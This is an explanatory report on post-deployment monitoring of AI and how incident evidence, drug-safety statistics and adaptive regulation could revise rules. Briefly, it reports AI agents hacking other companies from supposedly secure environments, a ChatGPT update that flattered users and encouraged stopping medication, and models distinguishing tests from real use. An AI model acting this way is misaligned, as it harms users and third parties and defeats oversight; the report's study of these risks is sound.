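# Post-deployment monitoring and the revision of AI rules

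## How evidence from use can change a rule

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about a product after people have started to use it. For drugs and medical devices, it is usually called post-market surveillance. The evidence includes reports of incidents (events in which a product caused or contributed to harm), reports of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and records of ordinary use. A manufacturer can respond by repairing or withdrawing the product, and a legislature or regulator can change the rules for every product of the same kind.

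The matter became pressing for artificial intelligence in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies that summer from supposedly secure internal environments, and that members of Congress had demanded urgent action.

### Why testing before release misses harms

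Some harms are too rare to show up in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but at a billion queries a day the model will give about 1,000 of them daily. If each query has a probability $p$ of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ queries is $1-(1-p)^n$. A tester needs roughly $3/p$ queries, or three million in this case, for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

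Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate the probability that each test query elicits the bad behaviour, which may be above zero even when a single answer looks fine. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to a larger number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method has worked across up to three orders of magnitude, which would extend a 1,000-query test to a million queries, still far short of a day's traffic. It also depends on the test queries resembling those real users will send.

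Tests before release often don't cover how an AI system will be used, because people find uses that nobody planned for. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described how people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that an AI system may also perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or it interacts with another AI system. Clinical trials are limited in the same way, because they follow a fairly small and uniform group of fairly healthy adults, while doctors later prescribe the drug to a wider range of people, sometimes for conditions the trial never covered.

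Even a test on the right subject can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment prepared with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, cites a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

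Finally, software changes after release. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, within about a year of its launch. An update whose rollout was completed on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, automated evaluations had generally looked good, and a small group of users had tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It found the problem through two days of monitoring after the launch. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and on the Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours.

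### The steps from event to rule

That was a fast repair of one product. Revising a rule after an event takes longer and involves more people. Someone records the event, someone detects a pattern, someone investigates, an authority acts on the product, and an authority revises the rule. An invented example shows how the evidence can get stuck at each step. A company sells pharmacies an AI assistant that calculates doses but sometimes confuses milligrams with millilitres in children's medicines.

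1. Recording: a pharmacist spots a wrong dose before handing over the bottle, corrects it and tells nobody.
2. Detection: thirty other pharmacists do file reports, some with the company, some with the drug regulator and some with their professional association. Nobody puts the thirty together. Nobody knows how many doses the assistant calculated either, so there is no denominator from which to work out a rate.
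3. Investigation: an analyst at the regulator notices that several reports mention units. This is a signal, meaning information strong enough to justify an investigation (the statistics of signals are a subject of their own). The company, however, has deleted its logs, and no law required it to keep them.
4. Product action: suppose the logs survive and confirm the fault. The regulator has power over medicines and none over software, so it can only ask the company for a repair.
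5. Rule change: the company agrees, the errors stop and the regulator closes the file. The rules for dosing software still require no check on units. A year later a competitor's assistant makes the same mistake.

The failure at the fifth step is easy to overlook, because by then the harm has stopped and everyone involved has done something useful. Real cases also skip steps. OpenAI withdrew its update before any outside body had investigated, and a legislature may rewrite a law after a scandal without waiting for anyone to establish the cause. Still, the later steps affect how useful the earlier ones are. Stein and Dunlop observe that incident reporting in healthcare works best when hospitals and regulators combine it with standardised corrective action.

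### Product actions, rule changes and the test for real feedback

A product action is a measure taken against one product under existing rules, such as a warning, restriction or withdrawal. A rule change alters a law, regulation, code or binding standard that applies to a whole class of products. OpenAI's rollback was a product action. The company also promised to reform its own launch process, for instance by letting behaviour problems block a release. Those reforms may well have protected its users, but they did not bind other developers, and OpenAI could drop them at any time.

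Guidance and voluntary codes cover a whole class of products. Departing from them is not in itself an offence, but other rules can give them force. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that in the United States a panel of scientists revises the recommended daily intakes of vitamins and other nutrients, and that the new figures then appear in the food labels the law requires. Similarly, the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice guides developers on how to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A change to such a document matters more when a binding rule relies on it, so it helps to record the document and the rule separately.

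Feedback from use to rules is real if someone can identify which rule changed, which data changed it, which body changed it, and how long the feedback lag was, counted from the first evidence of the problem. If nobody can, the feedback is nominal, however many reports came in. The data are the hardest to identify because rules also change in response to elections, lawsuits and lobbying, so a rule that changes after a monitoring report has not necessarily changed because of it. In the sycophancy case, the data, the body and a lag of a few days are all on record, but the feedback changed only the product and not a rule.

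A working system can fail this test, because a regulator may study new evidence carefully, conclude that the old rule is still right, and so have no changed rule to name. Passing the test shows only that evidence changed a rule, and the change may have made the rule worse.

### Planned adaptive regulation

Regulators can prepare for feedback when they write a rule, by scheduling a review and including a duty to gather evidence for it. This is called planned adaptive regulation. McCray and colleagues, who called the idea Planned Adaptation, required both a prior commitment to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

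McCray and colleagues searched US federal regulation, mostly in environment, health and safety, for cases where agencies gathered new evidence about a rule's effects and used it to revise the rule. They collected 32 reported initiatives for revisiting old rules. Over half failed the first test, which was whether the initiative had happened and had affected the substance of any rule. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that an agency had kept any of them. Some of the remaining initiatives changed rules without gathering new evidence about their effects, which the researchers called "changing without learning". Others were "learning without changing". For example, the federal highway safety agency published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used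 them to adjust a rule. Five programmes passed every test. The search was informal and the researchers say there may be more, but it suggests that the practice was rare.

The most developed of the five covers air pollution. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new standard. For particulate matter (fine particles in the air), Congress also paid for extra research, and a ten-year programme designed its studies to inform the coming reviews. The early standard targeted visible smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the EPA moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5 micrometres.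 The rule, the data and the responsible body are all easy to identify. The weak point is the lag, because the EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed.

In aviation, safety reviews follow events rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. It can only recommend changes, but the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, according to a count cited by McCray and colleagues. The Board was part of the Department of Transportation until Congress made it independent in 1975. Before that change, cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator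 and the White House had resisted the Board's proposed fixes.

All five programmes keep the people who assess the evidence apart from the people who decide on the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the executive agencies, and they saw no agency promote it enthusiastically. Officials had respectable reasons for their reluctance. Firms may resist complying with a rule that could soon disappear, a regulator that reverses itself looks weak, and reviewing old rules uses money that the agency needs for new ones. Regulated companies may also prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing. But if everyone regards a decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research that might show it was wrong.

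In *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015), the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) accepts that periodic revision can make rules less predictable and so discourage investment. It argues, however, that science and technology will change anyway, and that a review on a known date is easier to plan around than a rule that stays unchanged until a crisis forces an overhaul. That seems right where reviews happen on time, but less convincing where a court has to order them, as with the EPA.

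One tool in the studies that IRGC collected is a trigger, a measured indicator that sets off an adjustment already written into the policy. For AI, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) instead favours open-ended standards that give regulators discretion and do not specify exactly what information they need before they act. Its reason is that changes in AI systems and their uses are hard to predict, and it adds that such discretion only works with up-to-date information. The American record suggests some caution about pure discretion, because six promises of review left no trace. The air pollution reviews were late, but outsiders could sue because the statute set a date. A law could set the date of the review and a duty to collect evidence, and let the regulator decide how to respond to the findings.

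### The evidence dilemma

Evidence from use can change a rule only once the rule exists, and people disagree about when to make the first AI rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench useless or harmful measures, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, likewise warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that governments may get the clear evidence they need too late to use it.

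Rules written early can become outdated. Some existing rules place stricter duties on developers based on how much computing power they used to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a threshold based on training does not count. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) therefore advise lawmakers to include ways to update such thresholds and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

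A less obvious problem with waiting is that it may produce no evidence. Companies hold much of the information outsiders would need, and Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work. If nobody has to report anything, a regulator that waits three years may learn little. This is the best argument for starting with rules whose main purpose is to generate information. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events. Regulators could use the reports to act under their existing powers and to find gaps where they need new ones. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, already included a duty to report serious incidents, and California has since passed its own reporting law, SB 53. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess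 the effects of such requirements in detail.

Planned adaptive regulation lets a government adopt a modest rule early and correct it later, which eases the dilemma but does not remove it. AI capabilities improve from month to month, so even a five-year review held on time would come after many generations of models. A review that depends on observed harm also cannot help much against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens. For such risks, governments have to act on other evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies all count.

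## Turning incident reports into evidence

A reporting duty gives a regulator reports, but someone still has to work out whether they point to a problem. Thirty complaints about the invented dosing assistant could mean a dangerous fault, or only that many pharmacies use it. Drug regulators face the same difficulty because they often don't know how many people have taken a medicine. They usually get around this by comparing the reports on one drug with the reports on all the others.

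### Disproportionality analysis

The name for this comparison is disproportionality analysis. It needs only a database in which each adverse-event report names a drug and an event. The analyst chooses one drug and one event and sorts every report into a two-by-two table. Here is an invented database of 100,000 reports:

| | Event mentioned | Event not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | $a = 20$ | $b = 980$ | 1,000 |
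| All other drugs | $c = 200$ | $d = 98{,}800$ | 99,000 |

The event appears in 2% of the reports on the drug but in only about 0.2% of the reports on other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

$$PRR = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/1{,}000}{200/99{,}000} \approx 9.9$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. It divides the reports with the event by the reports without it, for the drug and then for all the others, and compares the two results:

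$$ROR = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{20 \times 98{,}800}{980 \times 200} \approx 10.1$$

For a rare event the two ratios are almost the same, because $b$ is then almost as large as $a+b$.

When there are few reports, chance can easily produce a high ratio, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. A common formula, which *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* applies to a pair of cancer drugs, is

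$$\exp\left(\ln ROR \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}}\right)$$

In the example, the interval runs from about 6.3 to 16.0. Nearly all of that width comes from the $1/a$ term, so the precision depends almost entirely on the 20 reports rather than the other 99,980.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds that analysts use most often. One rule requires at least three reports and an interval whose lower end is above 1. Another requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square (a measure of how far the table departs from what chance would produce) of at least 4. The example passes both easily, with a chi-square of about 138. Bayesian methods compare the observed count with an expected one. If the event were as common in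 reports on this drug as in the whole database, there would be 2.2 such reports instead of 20. The "information component" is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, here about 3.2, and analysts usually look for an interval entirely above zero.

When a drug and event pass this statistical screen, Cutroneo and colleagues call the result a signal of disproportionate reporting. Before it counts as a signal in the full sense, someone has to check whether the reaction is already in the product information and read the case descriptions, which often contain the timing and the patient's medical history. Cutroneo and colleagues regard the calculation as a first step that rarely supports a regulatory decision alone. It works best for rare, serious events that are often caused by drugs when they do occur, such as a dangerous heart rhythm called torsade de pointes.

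A study of two drugs that lower blood fats shows why the reading matters. In *Safety assessment of rosuvastatin-fenofibrate combination in the treatment of hyperlipidemia*, Li, Shan and Wu (2025) screened 3,587 reports on the drugs' combined use from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). They tested the 250 most frequent events, and 68 passed their thresholds. Even if the drugs had no effect on any of these events, about six of the 250 would pass the lower-bound threshold by chance. One of the 68 was rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that doctors already knew these drugs could cause, with a PRR of 7.24 and an ROR of 7.25. Diabetic nerve damage had a far higher PRR, 20.7, but patients may well have had diabetes before they took either drug. Li and colleagues did not adjust for existing illnesses, yet they concluded that the combination increased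 the risk of several disorders, the kind of causal claim Cutroneo and colleagues warn against.

### How publicity can produce the same ratio

Suppose that each year 200 people on the invented drug suffer the event, exactly as many as would have suffered it without the drug. Patients and doctors report 1% of these cases, so the database receives two reports. With the 980 reports of other events, that makes 2 in 982, and the PRR is about 1.0. Then a television programme links the drug to the event. The next year another 200 people suffer it, but patients and doctors report 10% of the cases. The database receives 20 reports, which gives the table above and a PRR of 9.9, even though no more people suffered the event than the year before.

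This is called stimulated reporting, or the notoriety effect. Something similar happened with reports of allergic reactions to mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. According to *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents* (Strom, Spetko and colleagues, 2026), reports of severe reactions drew international attention, but when doctors tested the patients and exposed them again, they found that most of the reactions were not allergic and did not recur. Heightened awareness and the expectation of harm had contributed to the over-reporting.

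Publicity can also hide a problem. Suppose lawyers advertise for people who suffered the same event on a different drug, and 1,800 extra reports come in. The event now appears in about 2% of the reports on other drugs, and the first drug's PRR falls from 9.9 to about 1.0, although the drug itself has not changed. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes this masking effect and two others. The spillover effect is a rise in reports on drugs similar to the one in the news. The Weber effect is a rise in reports just after a drug reaches the market, followed by a decline.

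Publicity alone is less likely to explain a large proportional reporting ratio (PRR) than a small one. It could fully explain a PRR of 9.9 only if it made people about ten times as likely to report that event for that drug. Li and colleagues also found a PRR of 1.31 for breathlessness, which a rise in reporting of about 31% would explain.

### Under-reporting, duplicates and the missing denominator

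Most harm never reaches these databases. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS* cites an estimate that people may report only 5% to 10% of serious events. If they reported 5% of every kind of event for every drug, the ratios would still be correct on average, because all four cells of the table would shrink in the same proportion. Uneven reporting biases the ratios. When a cancer grows during treatment, for example, doctors tend to blame the disease or a weak treatment, so they may not report it as a possible effect of the drug.

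Duplicate reports, by contrast, inflate counts. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that a patient, a health professional and the manufacturer may each report the same event. If nobody matches the three reports, a single case can meet the usual minimum of three.

The largest gap in incident reports is the missing denominator, the number of times the product was used. Strom and colleagues studied ultrasound enhancing agents, tiny gas-filled bubbles that doctors inject to see the heart more clearly. Serious reports on these agents in FAERS, the FDA's adverse event database, rose from 50 in 2014 to 350 in 2023. Serious reports on all drugs rose by 67% over the same period, and at that rate the 50 would have become about 84. General growth in reporting therefore explains about 34 of the 300 additional reports, or 11.2%. The other 89% could come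 from more use of the agents, more attention to them or more reactions, and FAERS lacks the dose counts needed to tell these apart.

A hospital network in Georgia did track how often the agents were used. Its staff gave them 181,759 times between 2021 and 2024 and recorded 39 serious reactions, about 2 per 10,000 uses. The rate there also peaked in 2023, which suggests that some of the national increase may have been real, though the network used one brand for 94% of the injections. Strom and colleagues think the national increase is likely an artefact of reporting and usage. They also call the agents safer than other contrast agents because the agents account for a smaller share of all FAERS reports. That comparison is weak without usage figures, since a more widely used product can attract more reports even if each dose is safer.

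### AI incidents in the news

The data available for applying these methods to AI are poorer. The best-known public collections of AI incidents hold mostly news stories. Drug databases code events with a shared medical dictionary, but the AI collections don't even share a definition of "incident".

Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm involving a deployed AI system to the AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Human editors check the submissions and group those about the same event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors read about an incident and send in the article.

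The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* takes clusters of articles from a news service and automatically sorts them, using language models, into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so an event that journalists return to weeks later can appear again as a new one. One entry dated 10 November 2026 concerns a June breach of an Australian government website, which was back in the news because the prime minister had announced an AI regulator. The models also apply the "hazard" label broadly. On the same day, they applied it to Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts and to a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years.

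Both collections are growing. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor. By mid-November the database's incident numbers had reached 1,828, and the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, 30% more than in the spring.

It would be a mistake to read this as a 30% rise in harm. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three quantities:

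$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

The number of reported incidents can rise while AI becomes safer to use. It would triple if people used AI three times as much, harms per use halved, and journalists covered twice as large a share of the harms. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure safety either, because it also falls when newspapers publish more AI news of other kinds, such as stories about AI companies' stock prices.

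Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incident IDs for May to July 2026, compared with 109 and 108 in the two preceding roundups. At least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch included a wrongful arrest from 2021. As Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out, late additions like this keep changing the totals for past years, which makes it risky to compare a recent year with an earlier one.

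A harm has to pass six filters before it appears in either collection. Somebody must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The people who run the database must then find the report and decide that it falls within their scope. If half the cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would pass all six. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking answer from an American chatbot to get through easily. They doubt that anyone would record a credit-scoring model that quietly penalised certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

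### Separating exposure from harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately and then comparing their trends. An analyst first writes a question that specifies the subject (which people or conversations to study), the opportunity (the conditions they must meet), the risk event (the harmful event to count) and the timeframe (the period in which to count it). The method, called SORT after these initials, requires the analyst to say exactly what counts as a case and what goes into the denominator.

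Next come estimates of harm and exposure for two periods. The best source is a direct count, such as compulsory crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if that fails, asks experts for a range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The two trends then place the question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
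|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

In the main test case, the researchers wanted to know how many conversations with US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm ended up with the chatbot encouraging these, or failing to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. No direct count existed, so they estimated the number of weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied this by OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

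They estimated harm from OpenAI's published test results, which implied that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September and 8% from October. Applying these shares to all chatbots, they estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by about two-thirds, but the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, so the classification was "mitigating". The researchers then ran a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. The classification was "mitigating" in 58.6% of runs and "escalating" in 9.8%, and the trends were too flat to classify in 31.6%.

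The separation is useful, because a count of harmful conversations alone would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous. But the improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rate, so the fall in harm per conversation is the fall in that rate. OpenAI measured the rate on what it called "challenging" conversations, so applying it to all conversations may overstate the harm. The rate may also be wrong for other companies' chatbots, whose share of users was growing. Comparing whole years also hides that, on these figures, the failure rate did not improve in the first seven months of 2025, while the number of users kept rising.

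The same case shows that a raw count of news reports can be a poor measure of incidents. A search of the OECD monitor produced 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and suicide, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The method could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce what they are doing and nobody reports most failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident reports work poorly for some harms. When a harm is very common, or too private for people to report, they recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

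### Sorting harms into phases

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had to act on incomplete case counts, so they often worked with broad phases of an outbreak in place of precise numbers. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, suggest doing the same for AI. They define six phases for a type of incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
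2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls work and cases are infrequent.

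Each phase has its own response, ranging from watching for early warnings to compulsory reporting and audits. To choose a phase, the researchers corrected the incident counts for reporting delays, divided them by a measure of use, and adjusted for media attention where they thought it distorted the counts.

Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check the result, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and disclose their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise the correlation much. When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the phases agreed in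 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database contained no incidents in just over half the months, but none of those months were in the first phase according to the state's records.

Part of the mismatch probably arises because the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the database included Tesla cars supervised by a human. Still, a regulator relying on the database would have missed several of the changes that the compulsory reports revealed. The number of database incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. That fall was not statistically significant, so the rate could also have been constant.

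Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should assign the phases, using both the incident data and their knowledge of the industry. They demonstrated this by identifying three turning points for self-driving cars from the incident reports: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022 and the accident in October 2023 that led Cruise to leave the market. This is plausible but a weak test, because the researchers already knew the history. They also assumed that companies would rarely make their cars less safe, so that risk depended mainly on the miles driven, but whether the cars have become less safe is what a regulator most wants to know.

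Their second case, deepfakes, had no compulsory reports to check against. To estimate use, the researchers counted the "stars" programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump remained under various statistical settings, but the phase was less certain. Applied strictly, the six-phase rules gave "endemic, mitigated", because the level was moderate and slowly declining. The researchers chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the underlying risk. Their judgement, rather than the data, therefore decided between two labels that call for different policies.

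In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". A database that collects news reports can therefore also prompt new ones, and anyone who later counts the articles may mistake coverage of its own claims for new evidence.

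### Reports from users, counted together

All these proposals start from incidents that somebody has already judged worth publishing. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting reports directly from ordinary people affected by a particular AI system. An administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

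ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows what users can contribute to monitoring. OpenAI credited its own monitoring with finding the problem, but Dai and colleagues consider the many complaints on Twitter essential. Users there showed the model validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Likes and reposts crudely aggregated these complaints, which worked because the fault affected almost everyone and made entertaining posts. At around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI took no comparable public action, perhaps because a rollback could not fix the problem, and perhaps because nobody had combined the individual accounts.

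How an organisation handles reports affects what it can learn from them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which US health agencies run, exists to find events that follow a vaccine unusually often, but doctors' descriptions of individual cases first drew attention to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men, and Dai and colleagues argue that a routine breakdown by age and sex would have revealed this sooner.

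Looking for affected groups brings back the problem of uneven reporting. Suppose one group makes up 20% of the applicants to a bank that uses an AI system for loans, but 40% of the people who report unfair treatment. Per applicant, its members report about 2.7 times as often as everyone else:

$$\frac{0.40/0.20}{0.60/0.80} \approx 2.7$$

A group that files more reports of unfair decisions than others may suffer more of them, or may be more willing to complain. A method by Dai and colleagues deals with this by assuming a limit on how far reporting rates can differ. For example, if a group files reports at 2.7 times the rate of others, and an analyst assumes that no group is more than 1.5 times as likely as another to report the same treatment, the group's true rate of unfair treatment is at least 1.8 times that of the others. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed limit, but other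 people can see the limit and dispute it.

It also matters who runs the reporting system. A developer that collects reports on its own product can check them against its usage records, which would supply the missing denominator, and can repair the fault itself, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside body has less information but can use publicity or the courts. FairFare, an independent project that gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, calculated their share of each fare. Dai and colleagues report that its figures helped drivers to organise and directly affected legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. YouTube responded publicly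 but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

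## Drug safety reports and their effect on the rules

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the potential risks it finds in reports about medicines, whereas YouTube did not have to disclose what it did with its users' reports. The FDA also posts what it did about each risk, so outsiders can count how often reports lead to action.

### From a report to a new label

Doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. A manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction missing from the drug's label must tell the FDA within 15 days. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction. For years the reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 the FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to combine seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year on drugs, devices, foods and other products. The new system publishes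 reports as they arrive instead of once a quarter, so outsiders can look for patterns sooner.

FDA staff regularly search the reports, using disproportionality statistics, and enter any potential signal in a tracking system. The signal then appears on a public quarterly list. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a listing means only that the agency is evaluating the signal. The evaluation may end with no action, a change to the label, a request for more data, or a suspension or withdrawal of the drug. The FDA can also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a compulsory plan for using a risky drug safely, for example by testing patients' blood.

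Some evaluations take a long time. The FDA archives a quarterly list once it has settled every signal on it, but it has not archived some lists from 2015. The list for July to September 2015 has a status date of October 2025, which suggests that at least one signal stayed open for about ten years.

The case of beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, shows how a report can lead to new warnings. FDA staff found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar dropped dangerously while the child was taking the beta-blocker nadolol for a haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. Doctors were giving various beta-blockers to children for unapproved uses, and the FDA didn't know how often. It opened an evaluation in 2021 and used insurance records to count the children on these drugs and the cases of low blood sugar among them. After combining the results with FAERS reports, other published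 cases and poison centre records, it approved new warnings for beta-blockers as a class, covering children and anyone else unable to say they feel unwell.

### How often a signal leads to action

In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Dhodapkar and colleagues followed all 603 potential signals from FAERS that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021 and took action on 322 of those (78.0%). Label changes followed 319 signals, and the FDA also issued safety communications or other public statements on 59. Of the 399 signals that were at least three years old, 27 remained unresolved.

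The researchers then checked whether published research supported the FDA's decisions. For the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, they found 1,712 relevant publications, 70% of which described only individual cases or series of cases. The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82 signals, and 57 of those had relevant published research. At least one study corroborated the FDA's action for 17 of the 57 (29.8%). The researchers also looked at public assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's system for searching insurance and health records. They found relevant assessments for four signals, and none corroborated the FDA's action.

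One explanation is that the FDA had good evidence that it didn't publish. Schneider (2022) notes in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* that FDA staff can see the full details of every report, trial data submitted by companies and the decisions of foreign regulators. Another explanation is that the FDA acts on thin evidence. Dhodapkar and colleagues, quoted by the medical news site HCPLive, wrote that the agency has "a low evidentiary threshold" for adding new adverse events to labels. Joseph Ross, the senior researcher, told Schneider that other evidence may have existed but the FDA hadn't documented any.

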